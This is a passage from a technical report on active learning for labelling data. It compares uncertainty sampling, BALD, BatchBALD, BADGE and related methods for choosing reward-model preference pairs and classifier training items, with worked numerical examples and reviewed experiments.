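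Mussmann and Liang suggest running a pilot study to estimate the final error, and using uncertainty sampling if that error is below about 10%. Reward models will rarely meet that condition when tested against individual labels. If two labellers agree 72% of the time and all comparisons are equally hard, each labeller picks the generally preferred response 83% of the time, so even a reward model that always picked it would have a measured error of 17%.

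### Why close pairs should teach the most

It may seem that a pair on which people split evenly is the worst one to label, because the label is a coin flip. Under the Bradley–Terry rule it is the best, provided that the rewards are linear. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, which could be the numbers a language model computes when it reads the text. Let z be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and p the probability that a person prefers the first. One comparison then carries the information

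p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is a matrix that records which features the pair tests and grows with the square of z's length.

The factor p(1 − p) reflects both the noise in the label and how fast the probability changes with the reward gap. Both are greatest at p = 0.5, where the variance and the slope are each 0.25. At p = 0.9 they are each 0.09. Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which gives 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If z has the same length, one label at p = 0.5 therefore gives as much information as about 2.8 labels at p = 0.9.

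This is consistent with BALD, which gave a score of 0 to a pair that every committee member rated at 0.5. When the committee's predicted gaps are close together, BALD is roughly half of p(1 − p) times their variance, which measures how unsure the model still is about the gap.

Mussmann and Liang's result follows from the same calculation. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth 0.25 each, while a random label is worth the average of p(1 − p), so

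saving ≈ 0.25 / average of p(1 − p).

Agreement rates give a rough limit on this saving for preference comparisons. Two people drawn from the same population choose different responses with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the disagreement rate. At 72% agreement, that average is 0.14, and the largest saving is a factor of 0.25 / 0.14, or about 1.8.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Average p(1 − p) | Largest saving |
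|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 72% | 0.14 | 1.8 times |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, separate group | 77.3% | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
| *TaP* | about 80% | 0.10 | 2.5 times |

A real reward model would save less, because it predicts people's choices imperfectly and its own average of p(1 − p) is higher. The calculation also assumes many labels and a z that varies as much among close pairs as among clear ones. If close pairs differed more in their features than clear pairs, the saving could exceed these limits.

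Close pairs may also take longer to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), comparisons took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes each. If a close pair takes three times as long as a clear one, a label worth 2.8 times as much gives slightly less value per minute of labeling. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports better results from choosing pairs with small predicted reward gaps, but the labels came from a synthetic judge instead of people, and the experiment assumed every pair took the same effort to label.

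### When close pairs teach little

**The responses are nearly identical.** Two answers that differ by one reworded sentence have similar rewards because z is short, so labeling them provides little information. A thorough answer and a concise one can also have similar rewards, even though z is long, because their many differences balance out. Uncertainty sampling ranks both pairs the same.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) built a synthetic test with 60 clear pairs, with z of length 1, and 40 close pairs, with z of length 0.15. A close pair gives at most 0.25 × 0.15², or about 0.006, of information. A clear pair with a reward gap of 0.8 gives about 0.21, or 38 times as much. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close pairs and did much worse than random sampling and the other methods. Zhao and Jun designed the test to expose this weakness, and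 they scored each method by how many preferences it could establish with confidence, not by its accuracy on new pairs. On real comparisons from Anthropic, uncertainty sampling lagged at first but later came close to their own method.

Their remedy is to score each pair by

width of the confidence interval for the reward gap − size of the predicted gap.

A pair of near-duplicates gets a narrow interval because z is short, so a small predicted gap alone no longer ranks it first.

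**The noise varies from pair to pair.** Bradley–Terry assumes that people are equally sensitive to the same reward gap, whatever the subject. They may well be less sensitive when comparing tax explanations than jokes. If sensitivity β multiplies the reward gap, it multiplies the information by β². An evenly split pair with β = 0.5 then carries 0.0625 of information, less than the 0.09 from a clear pair with β = 1. A reward model that assumes β = 1 everywhere would still choose the even pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β from 0.5 to 10 (error rates from 38% to 5%) as realistic for human labels, though it varies β only for a whole dataset at a time. Gleave and Irving suspect that uneven noise obscured the useful signal in their experiment.

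Labelling errors do not average out when they lean in one direction, as they can when labellers rely on the same shortcut. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought this happened because labellers under time pressure took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Labellers probably rely on such shortcuts most when they can't otherwise tell two responses apart. Selecting close pairs would then fill the training set with judgements based on shortcuts, although no experiment described here tested this directly.

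**Labellers want different things.** People with different priorities may split evenly over a pair, as with the two wedding toasts, and more labels won't settle which response is better. In *Safe RLHF*, the gains from separating helpfulness and safety suggest that differing priorities account for some of the disagreement, perhaps 5 to 7 points. Labelling companies can differ too. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one company gave strong preferences more often than those from another, although the second company's prompts may also have been easier.

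### A second label or a new pair?

If labels are noisy, a team could have several people label each pair instead of labelling more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if all comparisons were equally hard and every labeller, including the researchers, erred independently. If some pairs had been obvious and labellers had chosen at random on the rest, voting would not have helped. Much of the disagreement in that project was therefore noise that repeat labels can remove.

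That does not make repeat labels the best use of the budget. Under Bradley–Terry, a second label on the same pair carries the same information as the first, but about the same features. A label on another pair can also teach the model about features it has not yet tested. Taking a majority vote wastes some of the information as well:

| Chance that people prefer the first response | One label | Three labels, each used in training | Majority of three |
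|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

On a clear pair, the majority of three labels is no more useful than a single label. A team that already has several labels per pair should train on all of them, for example by using the share of people who chose each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four public datasets.

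Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. They found that discarding data generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that the labeller had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping, and excluding the workers with the lowest agreement did not help.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by contrast, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs improved the model steadily. The most likely explanation is that the two projects had different kinds of labels. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had learned a common standard, so their errors were largely random and more data averaged them out. A large unchecked mixture may contain errors that all go in the same direction, or pairs that add nothing new. Neither project compared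 second labels on existing pairs with labels on new pairs at equal cost, so the case for new pairs rests mainly on the calculation above.

The same reasoning applies to test data. Distinguishing a classifier that is right 72% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time took about 8,000 answers per classifier with error-free verdicts. If 17% of the verdicts are wrong at random, the measured gap shrinks to 1.3 points and the test requires about 20,500 answers per classifier. Using the majority of three verdicts reduces that to about 11,800 answers, but requires about 35,500 verdicts per classifier.

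Repeat labels are more useful as a check on the selection method. Before spending the budget on the pairs the model is most uncertain about, a team can have two people label 100 of them and 100 random pairs. If people agree on the uncertain pairs about as often as on the random ones, they can see a difference that the model misses, and more labels of that kind should help. If they agree only about half the time, the pairs are close, as the model predicted, and more labels can do little beyond refining its estimates. The difference between the two agreement rates has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so this check can distinguish 50% from 72% but not 65% from 72%. At the 10 to 70 cents per label that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, the 400 labels would cost between $40 and $280, and the team could still train on all of them.

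## Why is it wasteful to label the top-scored items together?

Uncertainty-based selection scores each item as if the reviewer were going to label only that item. Similar items get similar scores, so they end up together at the top of the list, and the reviewer answers much the same question repeatedly. If the pool contains many near-duplicates, this can make the selection worse than random sampling, even when every label is correct.

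Retraining the model after every label would remove most of the waste, but few teams can work that way. If retraining takes ten minutes, collecting 900 labels one at a time means 150 hours of waiting, compared with 90 minutes for nine rounds of 100. *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) adds that people need training for subtle labelling tasks, which is only worthwhile if they then have many items to label. Batches also let several people label at once. *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases* (2012) reports that larger batches shortened the running time much more than they harmed the choice of items. It suggests starting with small batches and doubling their size until the process is fast enough or the quality drops too low.

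### Counting the same information twice

Suppose the chatbot gave two customers the same answer, word for word. Half the committee gives that answer a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, and the other half gives it 0.1. Each copy's BALD score, the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy, is 0.53 bits. The two scores add up to 1.06 bits, but the two verdicts together can provide at most 1 bit, because they can only show which half of the committee is right, and both halves are equally likely to be.

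The correct figure comes from treating the two verdicts as one outcome with four possible results. The chance that the reviewer accepts both copies is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41, and the chance of rejecting both is the same. Each of the two mixed results has a chance of 0.09. The entropy of these four probabilities is 1.68 bits. Subtracting each member's own uncertainty about the two verdicts, 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, leaves 0.74 bits for the two labels together. The first label provides 0.53 of those bits, so the second adds only 0.21. It adds something because each member assigns a 10% chance to the verdict it doesn't predict, which makes a second verdict a useful check on the first.

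Further copies add even less information. The third adds 0.12 bits, and ten copies together provide less than 1 bit, although their scores add up to 5.3.

Suppose the pool also contains an answer on a different subject, for which half the members give 0.8 and half give 0.2, and that this split is independent of the first. Its score is 0.28 bits, so it ranks below both copies. Labelling this answer and one of the copies would yield 0.81 bits, more than the 0.74 from labelling both copies. Margin, entropy and least confidence have the same weakness because they also score items one at a time.

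Customers often ask the same things, so a chatbot's answers probably include many near-copies. According to *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), redundant data is very common in industry, but standard benchmarks leave it out. Benchmark results may therefore understate how much labeling effort near-copies waste in a real project.

### Scores that go out of date

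Each new label also changes what the model still needs to learn, so the scores become outdated while the reviewer works through the list. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 20 images of handwritten digits, ranked other images by BALD, then added labels one at a time, retraining after each. After about 50 labels, the new ranks of the images that had scored in the top 1% were negatively correlated with their original ranks. Among them, the images that had looked most informative now tended to rank lower, because the network had already been trained on similar images.

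They also tried choosing images from an old list without updating the scores. A list made after 20 labels, when the network was 73% accurate, worked as well as fresh scores for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. A list made after 120 labels, when the network was 93% accurate, still matched fresh scores after 50 more.

This suggests starting with small batches and using larger ones later, though Kirsch and colleagues left that idea for future work. The reviewer with 1,000 verdicts to give might begin with rounds of 20 instead of 100. The exact numbers come from an easy task and probably won't carry over to text.

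### Scoring the whole batch

*BatchBALD* introduces a score that applies the calculation for the two copies to a batch of any size:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H[average prediction for all b labels together] − average over parameter settings of Σ H[prediction for each item].

Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the program builds the batch one item at a time. It starts with the item that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds whichever item raises the joint score most. In the example, it would pick one copy first and then the unrelated answer, which adds 0.28 bits, compared with 0.21 for the other copy.

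Because each item adds less to the joint score of a larger batch than to that of a smaller one, the step-by-step method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The score measures how much the labels are expected to reveal about the committee's parameters, so the guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the finished model.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the joint entropy is a sum over every possible combination of labels. Ten answers with two possible verdicts each have 1,024 combinations, but 100 answers have about 10³⁰. The *BatchBALD* experiments calculated the entropy exactly for roughly the first four items in each batch and used up to 10,000 sampled combinations after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation for large batches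 that takes less computation.

*BatchBALD* tested the effect of duplicates by adding two slightly altered copies of every training image to a collection of handwritten digits. The network started with 20 labelled images and received ten more per round. BALD did worse than random sampling, and its performance fell further as the number of copies increased. Least-confidence selection did about as well as random sampling. The copies caused no difficulty for the BatchBALD method.

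BatchBALD also helped on the ordinary digits, reaching 95% accuracy with 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD. On a harder set of letters and digits with 47 categories, BALD could not beat random sampling even in batches of five, while BatchBALD beat both. Duplicates therefore make the problem worse, but it can also occur without them. The paper warns that neither score works well when some categories are much rarer than others in the test data, as would be the case for a chatbot that rarely gives a bad answer.

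### Cheaper ways to vary a batch

Batching does not have to reduce accuracy much. Gentile, Wang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* that a method balancing how informative the items are against how varied they are can match the best known error rates, with only a mild dependence on batch size. Several methods that need less computation aim for the same balance.

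**Sampling by score.** Kirsch and colleagues draw the batch at random, giving each item a probability proportional to a power of its score:

P(x) ∝ score(x)^β.

With β = 0 this method is random sampling, and with a very large β it takes the top of the list. Suppose 300 of the company's 100,000 answers are near-copies that score 0.5, and all the others score 0.05. The top 100 would all be near-copies. With β = 1, a batch of 100 drawn by score would contain about 3 near-copies, which is still about ten times their share of the pool. It would contain about 22 with β = 2 and 96 with β = 4.

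Kirsch and colleagues found that β = 1 generally worked well, and that its value made little difference to results on the digits. The example suggests that β could matter more when one group of answers scores far above the rest.

On digits with four copies of each image, sampling by BALD score clearly beat labelling the top-scored items together and came close to BatchBALD. On a large set of traffic-camera images with natural duplicates, sampling by score was slightly better than labelling the top-scored items together, and both were much better than random sampling. Labelling the top-scored items together can therefore still beat random sampling on realistic data with duplicates, though this experiment had only three runs.

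BADGE, the method in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), computes a vector for each item that describes how the network's last layer would change if it were trained on that item with its own prediction as the correct label. With two verdicts, the vector's length is proportional to (1 − p) times the length of the item's feature vector, where p is the probability of the likelier verdict. An item with p = 0.5 therefore has a vector five times as long as an item with p = 0.9 and an equally long feature vector.

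The program picks the first item at random, then picks each later item with a probability proportional to the squared distance between the item's vector and the nearest vector already chosen. A near-copy of a chosen item is at almost zero distance, so the program will almost never pick it. The program is also unlikely to pick confident items, because their vectors are short and lie close together.

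Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with five other selection methods and random sampling in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. BADGE had the best record overall, but plain margin sampling did equally well with batches of 100 or 1,000 and fell behind only at 10,000. However, Ash and colleagues trained with Adam and no data augmentation, and BADGE's lead was less consistent in Beck and colleagues' better-trained networks.

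Both methods are much faster than BatchBALD. Kirsch and colleagues timed how many seconds each took to choose a batch from 10,000 items in ten categories, not counting training:

| Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the BALD list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling by score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| BADGE | 9 | 82 | 409 |
| BatchBALD | 566 | 5,364 | 29,984 |

BatchBALD needed more than eight hours to choose 500 items.

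Cluster-Margin, a method from Citovsky and colleagues, groups the whole pool into clusters of similar items once, before selection starts. In each round, it collects more low-margin items than it needs and takes one from each cluster in turn, starting with the smallest. Suppose the ten answers with the lowest margins include seven about refunds, two about delivery and one about allergies, and the reviewer has time for four. Cluster-Margin would choose the allergy answer, one delivery answer, one refund answer and then the second delivery answer. Choosing the four answers with the lowest margins could give the reviewer four about refunds.

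They tested the method on Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs, with very large batches. The table shows how many labels Cluster-Margin needed to match the best result of each rival, as a share of the labels the rival used:

| Batch size | Compared with random sampling | Compared with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52% | 71% |
| 1 million | 35% | 37% |

At the smaller batch size, margin sampling was clearly harder to match than random sampling. At a million labels per batch, the two were almost equally easy to match, which suggests that margin sampling had lost most of its advantage.

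These methods may not beat simpler ones. In experiments on tabular data, *Is margin all you need?* (2022) found that plain margin beat random sampling by 1–3% on average and significantly outperformed Cluster-Margin. Margin and Cluster-Margin performed similarly only when the clusters were so small that both chose nearly the same items. Sampling items according to their BALD scores beat choosing the highest-scored ones, but the paper attributes this to the added randomness, which makes the method behave more like random sampling.

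Selecting items for variety without considering uncertainty can also do worse than random sampling. Ash and colleagues found that core-set selection did worse than random on their more complex image data when they used a simple network not designed for images, because the network's features were a poor measure of which images differed.

### Repeated prompts in preference data

Preference data often contain duplicates because teams collect several comparisons for the same prompt. The Reddit summarization dataset from Stiennon and colleagues has about 93,000 training comparisons but only about 14,000 different posts. Melo, Tigas and colleagues used this dataset to compare BALD with random sampling in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). Their committee consisted of small networks that took their input from a frozen language model with 7 billion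 parameters. They ran the experiment with five seeds, starting with 320 labelled comparisons and adding 320 per round for 75 rounds.

BALD did no better than random sampling, as Gleave and Irving had also found. Only about 70% of the prompts in each BALD batch were unique, so around 96 of every 320 labels went to a prompt that already had a label in the same batch. Random batches contained few repeats. BALD also failed to beat random sampling with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

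Melo and colleagues therefore added a term for how well the chosen prompts cover the pool. Their method, BAL-PM, repeatedly picks the comparison with the highest value of

BALD(comparison) + β × coverage(prompt), where coverage = log D − ψ(n + 1).

D is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour, measured on the language model's features, so it is large for unusual prompts. Here n is the number of prompts already selected within a distance of D/2 from the prompt, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's coverage by 1, the next by ½ and the one after that by ⅓. The program updates n after every pick but keeps the BALD scores fixed until the next round, so it doesn't need to retrain the committee within a batch.

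BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict new Reddit comparisons equally well, and the reduction was about the same with the larger language models. It needed 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text that was not in the pool. Sampling by BALD score alone also beat random sampling on the news summaries, but BAL-PM did better than BALD on both datasets.

Removing either part of the score made the results worse. Replacing BALD with the entropy of the average prediction also made them much worse, which Melo and colleagues attribute to the noise in preference labels.

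The comparison favours BAL-PM partly because random sampling repeats posts over the course of a project, even if it rarely does so within a batch. If every post had the same number of comparisons, 14,000 random labels would cover only about 9,300 of the 14,000 posts. Drawing one random comparison from each post would be a stronger baseline, since it would cover them all without any model. Some of BAL-PM's 33% saving may come from covering more posts rather than from using uncertainty.

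Melo and colleagues also tuned BAL-PM's settings on a validation set of about 33,000 labelled comparisons. A one-third saving on the roughly 24,000 labels in a full run is only about 8,000 labels, so a team that had to collect its own validation set of 33,000 would need more labels than it saved.

Melo and colleagues warn that the coverage term could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the language model's features, because each one would appear to lie in an unexplored region.

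A team can check for repeated prompts before paying for any labels by counting the different prompts in a proposed batch and in a random batch of the same size. If the proposed batch has far fewer, the simplest fix is to allow only one comparison per prompt in each batch. This would not catch reworded versions of the same question, but coverage or clustering could still help with those.

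## Does pretraining leave less for selection to gain?

Many teams now start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general features from a very large collection of text or images, and use people's labels only to teach it the task. This could make selection less useful, because with good features almost any sample of labels gives an accurate classifier. It could also make selection more useful, because good features may make uncertainty scores meaningful after only a few labels. Experiments support both expectations. Selection gains little where random labels already bring the classifier close to its best accuracy, but it can gain a lot when the pool contains rare cases that the classifier needs.

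### When random labels are nearly enough

Chan, Li and Oymak (2020), in *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning*, pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 images without using their labels, by teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same image. They then compared random sampling with core-set selection and VAAL, which both pick images unlike the labelled ones. In some runs they also used FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains the network to give the same answer for lightly and heavily altered copies of an unlabelled image. These are the accuracies with 250 labels:

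| Training | Random sampling | Core-set | VAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 40.9 | 43.0 | 44.4 |
| Pretraining | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| FixMatch | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| Pretraining and FixMatch | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

In the last row, random sampling with 250 labels matches the 94.7% that the pretrained network reaches with the whole training set labelled, so selection had no room to improve the result. Mussmann and Liang found that uncertainty sampling saves more labels when the final error is low, but that can only help while the error from random sampling is still well above the final error.

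Pretraining alone reduced VAAL's lead from about 3.5 points to 0.7, but the saving in labels hardly changed. Going from 150 to 250 random labels added 8.0 points without pretraining and 1.9 points with it. At those rates, VAAL's lead equaled the gain from about 45 extra random labels without pretraining and 38 with it. Both estimates are rough, because the pretrained results average only two runs and a lead of 0.7 points could be chance. Core-set and VAAL don't rank images by the classifier's uncertainty, so the experiment provides little evidence about entropy or margin.

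Mittal and colleagues did test entropy with a pretrained network, on a task that requires labelling every pixel of an image. After five rounds, choosing images by entropy beat random sampling by about 1.1 points in the overlap between predicted and true regions. When they also trained the network on the unlabelled images, random sampling improved by 4.1 points and no selection method beat it. In both experiments, selection still gave a small gain with a pretrained network, but not once the network also learned from the unlabelled images.

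### Scores that work from the second round

In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) extracted image features with DINOv2 and trained only a linear classifier on them. They added an average of one label per category each round and ran every experiment with five seeds. They report that on two of four image collections, uncertainty sampling was competitive with TypiClust from the second round onward. They found no sign that uncertainty scores performed worse with few labels, as they usually do.

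That result holds for a modified form of uncertainty sampling. On CIFAR-100, a program shortlists the 5,000 most uncertain images, groups them into 100 clusters and picks the image nearest the centre of each. It also applies dropout while scoring. The table compares this version with the plain scores, all starting from 100 random labels:

| Labels | Random sampling | Plain entropy | Plain margin | Entropy with clustering and dropout |
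|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 800 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| 1,600 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 91.4 |

Plain entropy did worse than random sampling at every budget, so good features did not remove its disadvantage. Plain margin beat random sampling at every budget on CIFAR-100. On photographs of food, it did worse than random sampling at about 200 and 400 labels and better at about 800.

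Most of the modified version's early lead comes from labelling a more varied set of images. TypiClust, which ignores the classifier's predictions, reached 78.9% accuracy with 200 labels, almost as high as the modified entropy score. If the 100 categories are equally common, 100 random labels miss about 37 of them. When Gupte and colleagues instead started with the images nearest the centres of 100 clusters, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 48.0% to 72.4%.

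Uncertainty-based selection became more useful in later rounds. On DomainNet-Real, a collection of photographs with several hundred categories, TypiClust finished the sixteenth round at 78.0%, behind random sampling at 82.2% and margin sampling at 84.0%.

Even a good method's lead over random sampling shrinks as more images are labelled. Gupte and colleagues' method, DropQuery, shortlists images whose predicted category changes under dropout, then clusters them. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it reached 88.8% accuracy with 200 labels, compared with 76.5% for random sampling. With 1,600 labels, the figures were 94.1% and 93.3%. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they got no lasting benefit from the unlabelled images. Their semi-supervised method, which spreads labels to similar images, raised accuracy at first but later lowered it.

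Better pretraining may increase the share of labels that uncertainty-based selection saves. *Plex* (2022) reports that margin sampling needed roughly 20% fewer labels than random sampling to match its best accuracy when the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs. After pretraining on JFT, a larger and more varied collection, it needed roughly 30% fewer.

The final classifier has to benefit from the pretraining too. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), a pretrained network chose CIFAR-10 images by their predicted loss, and a different network then trained on those images from scratch. Choosing the images with a pretrained network made the results worse for most labeling budgets.

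### Which of two cues defines the task

A small set of labels can fit more than one task. Suppose the reviewer has accepted ten polite, correct answers and rejected ten curt, wrong ones. The classifier can't learn from those verdicts whether tone or accuracy matters. A verdict on one polite but wrong answer would help settle it.

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) calls this problem task ambiguity. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of edited photographs that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the pool, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background, so a classifier can do well there by looking only at the background. In the test data, only half of the birds appear on their usual background.

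Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added five per round until they had 360. A random sample of 360 contains only about 18 mismatched images. Least-confidence sampling chose them much more often, and its accuracy was 11 points higher than random sampling's on average and about 25 points higher on the mismatched images.

They tested three other datasets. iWildCam holds photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In Treeperson, the task is to detect people in photographs where trees or buildings give a misleading clue. The Amazon task is to predict star ratings from review text.

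| Dataset | Gain over random sampling, in points | Labels random sampling needed, relative to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 | 5 times as many |
| iWildCam | 9 | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | 1 | 1.3 times |

On images, selection helped only when the network was pretrained. Without pretraining, it gave no benefit or made results worse, even after Tamkin and colleagues tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, the network without pretraining kept choosing images with water backgrounds, regardless of the bird. The pretrained networks chose images in which the bird and the background did not match.

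Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it makes both cues easy to separate with a linear classifier, but their test gives this only modest support. When a linear classifier had to identify which of the four combinations of bird and background an image showed, it was right 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% with untrained ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

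The pretraining data also mattered. On iWildCam, selection did not beat random sampling with a network pretrained on a smaller image collection, but it did with two networks pretrained on a larger one. On images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look very different from the pretraining images, selection did no better than random sampling or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues add that the method needs fairly reliable labels and can't find kinds of examples that are missing from the pool.

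The advantage on Waterbirds grew as mismatched images became rarer in the pool. When they are common, a random sample contains enough of them to show which cue matters.

### Fine-tuning and prompting language models

A pretrained language model's scores also mean little until it has learned the task properly from a few labels. In *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning*, Margatina, Barrault and Aletras (2021) compared ways of fine-tuning BERT on five text-classification tasks, with five seeds each.

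Models were usually trained for three passes over the labelled data, which is only 21 steps with about 100 labelled questions and 16 per step. Margatina and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes and stopped when the error on a validation set was lowest. They also continued BERT's pretraining on the unlabelled texts in the pool to adapt it to that kind of writing.

Both versions chose texts by entropy. With 2% of the data labelled, the new recipe beat the usual one by 45 points on the TREC questions, 30 on a set of encyclopedia entries and 12 on film reviews. Under the usual recipe, the accuracy curves for random sampling and four selection methods were mostly close together. Entropy generally did best, but the recipe mattered far more than the choice of method.

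The recipe also requires labels for a validation set. For TREC, this set held 546 questions, more than five times the roughly 98 that the model had for training at that point. Tamkin and colleagues avoid the need for a validation set by stopping when the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value. In 12 paired runs on Waterbirds, least-confidence sampling reached 85.6% accuracy with this rule and 83.6% with a validation set.

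A team can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BERT, a newer version of BERT and five larger embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, on ten text-classification tasks with five seeds. Among the methods for choosing the first texts to label, TypiClust won most often up to about 250–300 labels, after which random sampling was competitive. TypiClust's advantage was large on banking questions with 77 categories and almost nothing on a task with two. This fits the image results, since a random start rarely misses one of two categories.

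In the later rounds, margin did very well on some datasets, while entropy and BADGE were more dependable across tasks and often did better with better features, but no method was best in every case. Rauch and colleagues also report that better features shortened the early phase in which training on varied items helps more than training on uncertain ones. They set each task's budget at the point where random sampling with BERT's features stopped improving. The larger models may have levelled off sooner, in which case the methods would differ little in the last rounds.

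The reliability of uncertainty scores is also a concern for larger fine-tuned models. In *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, Lakshmi Narayanan and Machireddy (2025) add a term to the training objective that pushes the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. They report that selection then matched or beat more elaborate methods with much less computation, but this result doesn't show how much selection gains over random sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a case where uncertainty-based selection failed in preference training with modern language models.

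Selection works differently when a team prompts a model instead of training it, because the labelled items go into the prompt as worked examples. *ALLabel* (2025) cites work by Gonen and colleagues in which examples with low perplexity, meaning text the model finds unsurprising, often worked best. This is some evidence against choosing the items a model finds most surprising. However, perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, and a model can find a sentence unsurprising and still be unsure how to label it.

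### Gains that an average can hide

Selection's large gain on Waterbirds depends on the test data being balanced between matched and mismatched images. In a random sample of the pool, only 5% of the images would have been mismatched, so a 25-point gain on those would have added 1.25 points to average accuracy. But an 11-point average gain on the balanced test data implies that accuracy on the matched images fell by about 3 points. With 95% matched images, selection would probably have lowered average accuracy by about 1.6 points. This estimate is approximate because the groups differ in size.

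A chatbot company could miss a useful gain in the same way. Suppose 1% of its answers quote an old price. A classifier trained on random verdicts catches 40% of them, and one trained on selected verdicts catches 90%. If the two perform the same on all other answers and the first is 95% accurate overall, the second is 95.5% accurate. By the same formula as before, detecting that half-point difference would take about 28,000 randomly chosen test answers per classifier. On a test set of 30 answers with old prices, the first classifier would be expected to catch 12 and the second 27, a difference that would be easy to see. Finding 30 such answers at random means checking about 3,000, although searching for the old price would be faster.

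The gain on rare cases matters only if the company gives them more weight than their frequency alone would. Extra weight may well make sense for a wrong price, but probably not for an unusual greeting. The company should decide how to weight cases before it compares methods, because otherwise it could pick whichever test makes selection look good.

The company may not know all the important groups in advance. On the Amazon reviews, Tamkin and colleagues also measured accuracy for the tenth of reviewers on whom the model did worst. Selection gained 2.5 points there, compared with 1 point on average. The company could likewise group its test answers by customer or subject and measure accuracy on the worst groups, as long as each group has enough answers for a reliable estimate.

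## Can an ensemble of fine-tuned reward models tell what it does not know?

Gleave and Irving tested reward models fine-tuned from the same language model and found that disagreement among them was a poor guide to their errors. Using that disagreement to choose comparisons did no better than random sampling. Query by committee and BALD assume that models trained on the same labels will disagree where those labels don't settle the answer. But reward models in an ensemble often start as copies of one pretrained language model, so they share its gaps in knowledge. Ensembles of small networks trained from scratch have done better, mostly on simulated robots and video games.

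### Choosing comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They replaced the last layer of each copy with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned every layer on people's comparisons of summaries. The copies differed in their random last layers and in their training data. For each copy, they gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each copy learned from about half of the labels.

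The pool was the set of about 93,000 Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For each of 4,096 labels, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the highest score. Gleave and Irving tried three scores:

- Uncertainty: how close the predicted probability is to 0.5.
- Variance: how much the members' probabilities differ from one another.
- Thompson sampling: the reward that one member, picked at random for each label, predicts for the candidate.

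Over five seeds, none of the three was significantly more accurate than random sampling on new Reddit comparisons. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles.

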